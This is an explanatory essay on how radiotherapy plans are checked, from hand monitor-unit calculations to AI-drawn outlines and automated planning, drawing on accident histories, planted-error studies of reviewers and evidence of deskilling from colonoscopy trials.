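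The guidance also distinguishes between active and passive checks. Approving a figure on a screen is passive, and people who do it repeatedly tend to see what they expect. Typing in a depth is active, because the checker must first find out what the depth is. By this standard, software that imports everything is a step backwards, because it removes the need to think about the values as well as the typing errors.

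*Towards Safer Radiotherapy* asks staff to confirm separately that a plan's monitor unit calculation is correct and that the number of monitor units is reasonable compared with expectation. The guidance assigns the second check to the prescribing doctor as well as the planner. Software checks the calculation very well, but judging whether the number is reasonable requires a sense of normal values.

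For common treatments, such as those for the prostate and breast, the guidance therefore suggests lists of the monitor units normally expected for each beam arrangement. These lists take almost no effort to use, but they are crude, because ranges wide enough to fit patients of all sizes will not reveal an error of 5%. Somebody also has to revise them whenever the technique changes. In Épinal, a list from the years of fixed wedges would have made the dangerous 332 MU look normal and the correct 274 MU look low.

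### Does recalculation find real errors?

Chan and colleagues found no errors in the Hamilton comparison, although they went back to the patients' charts for every difference above 5%. They also rechecked a random sample of 100 charts and found no copying mistakes. The comparison did lead the department to improve its check by correcting for small corner blocks more often. When Chan and colleagues made that correction in a sample of 100 prostate beams, all the differences were well within 2%.

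The European audit suggests that a planning system that another hospital had set up badly would have given a different result. *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations* cites a report from IROC-Houston, a group that audits hospitals' radiation doses, in which most errors in modulated treatments involved the planning system's dose calculation. An independent recalculation is meant to find this type of error.

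The main alternative to recalculation is measuring each patient's plan in a phantom, which has a poor record of detecting errors. A page of Task Group 219's report, included by Mechalakos and colleagues, cites studies in which such measurements detected only 5% of errors in modulated plans. In 2019 Kry and colleagues compared the two methods and concluded that independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement in detecting unacceptable plans.

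*Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021), from the manufacturer Sun Nuclear, lists as a misconception the idea that recalculation is more sensitive than measurement. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells measuring devices, though it also sells checking software. Its position also has a sound argument behind it, because only a measurement, in a phantom or on the patient, can detect a leaf that sticks or a machine whose output has drifted since the last calibration.

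The poor record of measurement may also be partly due to how hospitals judge the results. Kry and colleagues, as Sun Nuclear quotes them, criticise traditional methods "as implemented clinically", which leaves room for better ones. *COMP Report*, a national survey of Canadian practice, found that most centres had adopted several recommendations from another AAPM group, including a dose limit of 3% and a pass rate of 95%. But most centres that measured VMAT plans still allowed a distance of 3 mm instead of the recommended 2 mm, and a looser limit lets more faulty plans pass, whatever the detector.

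Recalculation has also spread to treatments that never had a practical hand method. *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy* reports a program for proton beams, which stop at a depth that depends on their energy. For clinical plans, more than 95% of points passed with limits of 3% and 3 mm, and the program's point doses differed from measurements by 0.7% on average. These results show that two correct calculations agree. To learn how many errors such a program would catch, physicists would have to put errors into the plans deliberately and count how many it flagged.

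National accident figures can't settle the question either. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, British hospitals reported 181 radiotherapy incidents affecting 338 patients between May 2000 and August 2006, or about 40 per 100,000 courses of treatment. The College judged that 24 were likely to have had clinically significant consequences. These rates are low, but like other accident records, they leave out the errors that checks caught.

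### Should anyone still calculate by hand?

The dispute concerns conventional beams, for which a hand calculation is still practical, and what staff should do besides reading the software's result.

One argument for leaving the checks to software is that it is consistent and can check more of the plan. A program applies the same checks to the hundredth plan of the week as to the first, whereas the Royal College of Radiologists warns that people tire of data checking and should do it only for short periods. Software can compare the dose in the spinal cord and the lungs as well as at one point in the tumour, and it avoids slips such as forgetting to double the depth dose. In the same guidance, the College recommends that departments drop redundant checks because they distract staff from the ones that matter. A hand calculation that only repeats what a good program has already done, with the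 same beam data, is close to redundant.

The case for the hand calculation rests on what it requires of the planner. To arrive at 246 MU, a planner has to know how many beams there are, how deep the tumour lies and whether there is a wedge, and has to commit to a number before seeing the computer's. A planner can read a green tick on a screen without doing any of this. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* warns that people who rely on automated systems tend to lose expertise they no longer use, and that people without experience find it hard to recognise an error in a system that has always been right before.

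A checker could keep much of this benefit without the full calculation by writing down a rough figure from the prescription, the depth and the number of beams before opening the software's report. For a conventional beam this takes a minute, and it would have exposed the factor-of-two error in Edinburgh. The estimate would be too rough to find an error of 5%, which the software is good at finding. The two checks also tend to fail for different reasons, so a department gets more protection from a program and an estimate than from two programs that use the same data.

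*Towards Safer Radiotherapy* asks departments to audit how often their checks find anything. The results could help decide whether to keep a check, but serious errors are so rare that even several years of records can mislead. Hamilton's record of no errors in 13,776 beams is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 4,600. The department treated nearly 4,000 beams a year, so it could have had almost one error a year and, with some luck, still found none in three and a half years. An audit there would have suggested the check was a waste of time.

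## What does this history say about checking plans made by AI?

The checks described so far begin after somebody has decided what to treat. The work AI has taken over mostly comes before that point. Someone first has to outline the tumour and the nearby organs on the slices of a CT scan, which is slow and repetitive by hand. Developers train a program on scans that people have already outlined, and the program then outlines the organs on a new patient's scan. Staff correct the outlines and approve them.

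Some programs also help with the plan itself, using data from past treatments to choose beam angles and dose patterns, according to *The use of artificial intelligence in stereotactic ablative body radiotherapy*, a review of liver cancer treatment. Such a program can predict what dose each organ should receive in a good plan for the new patient, and ordinary planning software then searches for machine settings that come close to those doses.

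A few systems do nearly all of the planning. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system for clinics in poorer countries. The user uploads a CT scan and fills in a short form with the prescription, the parts to treat and the safety margins around them. The system then draws the outlines and makes the plan.

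### Who uses it, and under what rules?

AI is used far more often for outlining than for planning. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people in the field, mostly oncologists and physicists, and 85% said they used AI. Of those users, 88% used it for outlining and 23.5% for treatment planning. The respondents came from a mailing list and a conference, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. About two thirds of the 163 oncologists and physicists surveyed in German-speaking countries for *Contouring in transition* reported routinely using AI outlining. Six of the eight English hospital trusts in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* were using it by the end of the study.

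In England, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, has approved the use of several outlining programs (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, 2023). Its *Information for the public* says that a healthcare professional will always review the outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) covers how to choose a program, test it before use and define what it is for. A national group convened by the College has since published consensus recommendations, which Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein summarize in *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (2026).

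The Royal College of Radiologists also wants hospitals to adopt the software faster. Its *Briefing on AI to support radiotherapy auto-contouring* says the software can cut the time from scan to finished plan by up to nine days, and that Britain has 15% too few clinical oncologists. The shortage is a good reason to use AI, but the same overworked oncologists have to review the contours it draws.

Regulators in the United States and Europe take a similar line. The systems they have approved for replanning during a treatment session count as assistants, according to *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026). A clinician has to approve the outlines, and a physician and a medical physicist have to approve the plan. Safety therefore depends heavily on which errors these reviewers can detect.

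### What would an independent check be?

| Step | What a checker can compare it with | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Dose from the machine settings | A recalculation or a measurement | Very little |
| Prescription and margins | The oncologist's written instructions | Whether the instructions suit the patient |
| Outlines | Another person's or program's outlines | Where the tumour or organ ends |
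| Balance between tumour and organs | The department's dose limits | Which of several acceptable plans is best |

The dose is the easiest part to check. However a plan is made, it ends as a list of leaf positions and monitor units, and conventional checking software can recalculate the dose these will deliver. A dose predicted by an AI is only a goal until it has been turned into such a list.

But the recalculation takes the plan's outlines as given, so it can't reveal that the AI has left out a strip of the prostate.

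Outlines have no exact reference because experts disagree about them. Researchers usually measure agreement with the *Dice coefficient*:

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (volume A + volume B)

The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between two outlines, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to outline the same 15 prostates by hand. Their average Dice coefficient was 0.78. If the two outlines had the same volume, about 22% of each would lie outside the other. Two competent people may differ this much when outlining a prostate, whereas a 5% difference between two hand calculations from the same tables is a sign of a mistake.

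The balance between tumour and organs is harder still to check. The instructions that Court and colleagues used allowed no more than 3% of the rectum to receive 60 Gy, and preferably no more than 1%. Software can test both limits. But one plan might cover the tumour fully and give 60 Gy to 2.5% of the rectum, while another gives it to 1% and covers the edge of the tumour slightly less well. Both may be acceptable, and the better choice depends on where the cancer is likely to have spread and how much the patient fears bowel damage.

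### Can reviewers find planted errors?

Court and colleagues tested reviewers by putting errors into automated plans. They used the Radiation Planning Assistant to plan prostate treatments for 20 patients, half of them chosen as difficult cases. Five plans contained a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both. Five physicists at M.D. Anderson, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all the plans as they normally would. They had the department's standard instructions but not the form on which the user had entered the details.

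The wrong prescriptions were 66 Gy instead of 60. Court and colleagues report that the physicists detected 80% of them and never questioned a correct one. (The exact rate is uncertain, because the list of cases contains two wrong prescriptions and the results refer to three.)

The margins were much worse. Planners add a margin around the target because organs move and daily positioning is never perfect. The instructions specified 6 mm around the prostate, reduced to 4 mm at the back, and 5 mm around the lymph nodes, but four plans had 3 mm everywhere. These plans met their dose goals for the target as the system had drawn it. For the target with the correct margin, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

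Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three found all four, but they also objected to many of the 16 plans with correct margins. The published rates work out to 14, 11 and 6 wrongly flagged plans. For the physicist who wrongly flagged 14, finding every error is weak evidence of skill, because someone who flagged plans at random that often would find all four 59% of the time. For the one who wrongly flagged 6, the chance is only 2%, so that physicist probably could recognise a wrong margin, though not reliably enough to avoid false alarms.

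Neither of two hints improved the physicists' poor performance. In half of the plans, the name of each target included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". Court and colleagues then added a reference outline 5 mm outside the original target to ten of the plans. Some physicists had measured margins on the screen, which is awkward for a curved surface in three dimensions. Another physicist had recreated the margins in a second planning system, which draws them slightly differently, so correct plans looked wrong. In Edinburgh, staff had become too ready to dismiss a real alarm because they found the checking program awkward.

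The study was small, and all the reviewers worked at one hospital. A quarter of the plans contained an error, far more than reviewers would normally encounter. In a clinic, the oncologist and radiographers would also see the plan. Still, two out of five physicists did not check a setting that could leave part of the target underdosed. Adding more patients to the study would not change that finding, though reviewers at other hospitals might do better.

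An earlier experiment by Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, also had uneven results. They tested an automated system at the points where people have to act. After they fixed several weaknesses, users detected most errors at key steps. But nobody detected any errors when uploading and approving the outlines, a step performed by staff who weren't trained to check them. Approval by an untrained person can satisfy a rule that someone must review the outline without making the patient any safer.

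### Does a reviewer see past the computer's outline?

Guberina and colleagues studied bladder cancer treatment in which staff adapt the plan at each session. The bladder changes shape from day to day, so a program transfers the target outline from one scan to the next and a physician corrects it. The researchers chose 13 pieces of the target's surface where two transfer methods differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the true position. Thirteen physicians corrected the outlines without knowing which method had produced them.

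If the physicians had corrected every outline fully, the method whose outline started further from the truth would have ended further away only about half the time. Instead, it ended further away in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. The physicians had noticed that something was wrong, because they moved the worse outline more in 119 of the comparisons, but they didn't move it far enough.

This comparison gives only the order of the two outlines, so a remaining difference of 1 mm counts as much as one of 6 mm. The transfer methods also used conventional image matching, guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum. The study is therefore better evidence about correcting computer-made outlines in general than about AI.

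Arjmandi and colleagues found a related effect with an AI program. Two oncologists drew outlines by hand, then corrected outlines drawn by the AI. The overlap between the two oncologists' prostate outlines (Dice coefficient) rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But for the prostate and rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer than the manual ones to a reference drawn by three experts. The researchers suggest automation bias as one possible reason. The oncologists may also have left small differences alone because they thought them clinically unimportant. When the researchers made new plans for each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's criteria.

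More consistent outlines are useful because a patient's treatment should not depend on who is on duty. But agreement between two people is a weaker check when both start from the same outline. The two Edinburgh radiographers agreed on 493 monitor units partly because they shared a method.

Much larger effects have appeared in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

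*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a milder result from a computerized diagnostic system, where clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The paper suggests reminding users that they remain accountable, showing them how uncertain the AI's output is, and training them in the situations where it is unreliable. That training would probably have helped in Court and colleagues' experiment, where some reviewers did not know that margins needed attention.

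### Fewer corrections, or less checking?

Hospitals can also measure how much their staff change the AI's outlines. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,255 patients at one hospital over the 18 months after it introduced AI outlining. The share of organ outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%.

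Mason and colleagues link the changes in editing to new versions of the software, adjustments in local practice and less editing where it made no clinical difference. These are good reasons to edit less, and they may account for the whole change. But the same trend would appear if staff had stopped looking carefully. A hospital could test for this by occasionally giving reviewers an outline with a known error, as long as someone removed it before treatment.

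Few departments seem to examine the matter at all. Of the eight English trusts, only two reported an audit of their AI outlining.

National incident reports don't yet show how much harm AI outlining causes. The latest edition of *Safer radiotherapy* analyses 25,831 reports from British providers for 2024 and 2025, and 97% of the events had little or no effect on patients. The proportion involving equipment and IT failures rose from 10.3% in 2021 to 17.0% in 2025. The report links the growth in reportable incidents particularly to imaging that staff had to repeat after equipment faults, so it would be wrong to attribute the increase to AI. AI outlining is not among the main trends the report lists.

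A bad outline is also unlikely to be reported unless a colleague sees it. A patient whose plan misses 5 mm of tumour is no more likely to notice than the underdosed patients in North Staffordshire were. An AI program could therefore keep missing the same strip undetected for a long time.

### Lost practice

Many staff expect AI to weaken skills. Nearly half of the respondents to *Contouring in transition* worried that trainees would learn less about anatomy on cross-sectional images. Of the 42 people who wrote comments for Sohn and colleagues, ten mentioned over-reliance or loss of skill, and some respondents worried about trainees who accept AI results uncritically. HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026) reports that in a King's College London study, staff at five English cancer centres were overwhelmingly positive about AI first drafts, though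 some clinicians fear losing skills.

Concern about losing skills to automation predates the current software. Bourbonne, Laville and colleagues surveyed young French oncologists for *Excitement and Concerns of Young Radiation Oncologists over Automatic Segmentation* (2023) because senior academics had raised this concern. Sohn and colleagues also cite a 2020 Australian survey that found concern about skill loss from automated planning.

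Opinions can show how much manual work has gone, but not whether anyone has become worse at outlining. In the German-speaking survey, 89% reported saving time on outlining organs, and about 41% put the saving at 11 to 20 minutes per patient. Much of that time was probably drudgery for an experienced oncologist, but some of it gave trainees practice in recognising where one organ ends and the next begins.

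### What happened to colonoscopists?

The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector, which marks suspicious spots on the screen, in late 2021. The detector was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

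Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they had already learned to find adenomas without AI.

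The study's weakness is its before-and-after design. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera, which is when most of the searching happens.

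Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes AI days comparable with days without AI, but no centre went without AI throughout the same winter, so there was no comparison group to show whether detection was falling anyway. The largest drops were at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, which could partly reflect an unusually good autumn followed by a return to normal.

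Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, raises several of these objections and adds that the study does not clearly describe how patients entered it. Zhou also notes that detection was below the American target of 35% throughout. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any loss may have involved mainly less dangerous growths.

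A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

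| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's odds of finding a polyp had changed significantly from the first phase to the last. A modest loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with odds from 24% lower to 12% higher. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and by then they had more than a year of further practice.

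Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. In an earlier experiment that both teams cite, doctors moved their eyes less when the detector was on. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI could carry that habit into days without it.

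If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors lost some vigilance but kept their skill. That resembles most of the radiotherapy accidents, in which staff probably still knew how to do the calculations but had stopped doing them. This is only partly reassuring for radiotherapy departments, because they use AI outlining every working day and rarely spend months at a time working manually. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens after ten years, or to people who never learned to work without AI.

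### Where the precedent holds

Budzyń and colleagues compare their findings with research in mammography and psychology, not radiotherapy. Applying the history of hand calculation to AI outlining means inferring from the accidents, and the inference works better for some kinds of error than for others.

This history is most relevant to AI plans when a check depends on knowing what the program has already done. In Court and colleagues' experiment, the automated system correctly applied the margins on the form. The plan looked right on its own, and a reviewer could find the mistake only by asking which margin the system had used. Staff at North Staffordshire similarly needed to ask whether their program had already applied the distance correction.

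Frequent software changes make that question harder to answer. Two of the eight English trusts changed their AI outlining program during the study, and another had used three programs in consecutive years. Staff might learn, for example, that one program always stops outlining the rectum 1 cm too low, and extend the outline themselves. If they keep doing this after switching to a program that draws the full length, the outline will be 1 cm too long. This would be a double correction, like those in North Staffordshire and Glasgow.

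The precedent also holds when staff come to use a skill only rarely. The Edinburgh radiographers made their error in a type of calculation they did only about once a year. Staff who review AI outlines look at anatomy every day, which preserves some of the skill, but they seldom outline a scan from scratch. In the English study, it was not feasible for the departments that used AI to return to manual outlining, even for a comparison.

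### Where it is weaker

The old planning programs did the same calculation every time. In North Staffordshire the program was also correct, and one full hand calculation would have exposed the staff's repeated error. An AI outlining program may also give the same outline whenever it receives the same scan, but nobody can use a written formula to predict what it will draw for a new patient. It can be right for 50 patients and then wrong for one with a metal hip or an unusually full bladder. Testing before use is still necessary, but it can't replace checking each patient's outlines.

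Scattered errors of that kind are less likely than a consistent error to harm a thousand patients in the same way. A hospital might hope to find a consistent error by averaging the corrections its staff make, but this only works if they correct the outline fully. If reviewers tend to undercorrect, as in Guberina and colleagues' study, the average correction will underestimate the error.

In North Staffordshire and Glasgow, people made the decisive mistakes after the computer had produced its figures. Automation can remove the manual steps where such mistakes happen, as electronic transfer already has in many departments. These two accidents are therefore poor evidence that people will accept an AI's bad judgement. The Panama accident is closer to that situation, because the program calculated the wrong treatment time and the physicists copied it. The experiments with mammograms and bladder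 outlines are better evidence than any of these accidents.

The problem may be worse for outlines than this history suggests. Departments could manage without much of their skill in hand calculation because the dose has a right answer that a second program can calculate. No program can supply the right outline in the same sense, so the reviewer needs to know what the organ should look like, which people used to learn largely by drawing it.

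### Could automated checks do better than people?

Programs can probably check much of the plan. A program that compares the entered prescription with the oncologist's instructions will always detect 66 Gy entered instead of 60, if someone has recorded the instructions separately. It can also measure a margin in every direction, which the physicists at M.D. Anderson found difficult. Differences between planning systems need not cause constant false alarms, because Court and colleagues think it reasonable to expect agreement to within 1 mm, and the planted errors at the prostate were mostly 3 mm.

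Court and colleagues recommend automated verification, but they put three simpler measures ahead of it. A clinic could set its usual margins as the default so that nobody has to type them in. The form could warn anyone who changes those margins, and reviewers could use a checklist of high-risk items. Court and colleagues list training and warnings in the manual last, because many users never read manuals and forget what they learned in training. They add that further studies are needed to show how well each measure works.

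Software can also help check outlines. Without tiring, it can flag a bladder of improbable size, a gap between two slices or a kidney on the wrong side. A second AI program could draw its own outlines and flag where they differ from the first program's. But the two programs may make the same mistake if the developers trained both on similar patients, or on outlines that followed the same convention. Hospitals had this problem when their checking software used the planning system's beam data, and they could solve it by measuring the beam again. The nearest equivalent for an outline is to have a clinician draw the doubtful part before seeing either program's version.

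AI may also improve the final result even if people become worse without it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with the detector, compared with 31.9% before they had it. A hospital might reasonably trade some unaided skill for a gain of that size, if the detector is always available. The trade is less favourable in outlining, because the hospital relies on the same skill to notice when the AI is wrong.
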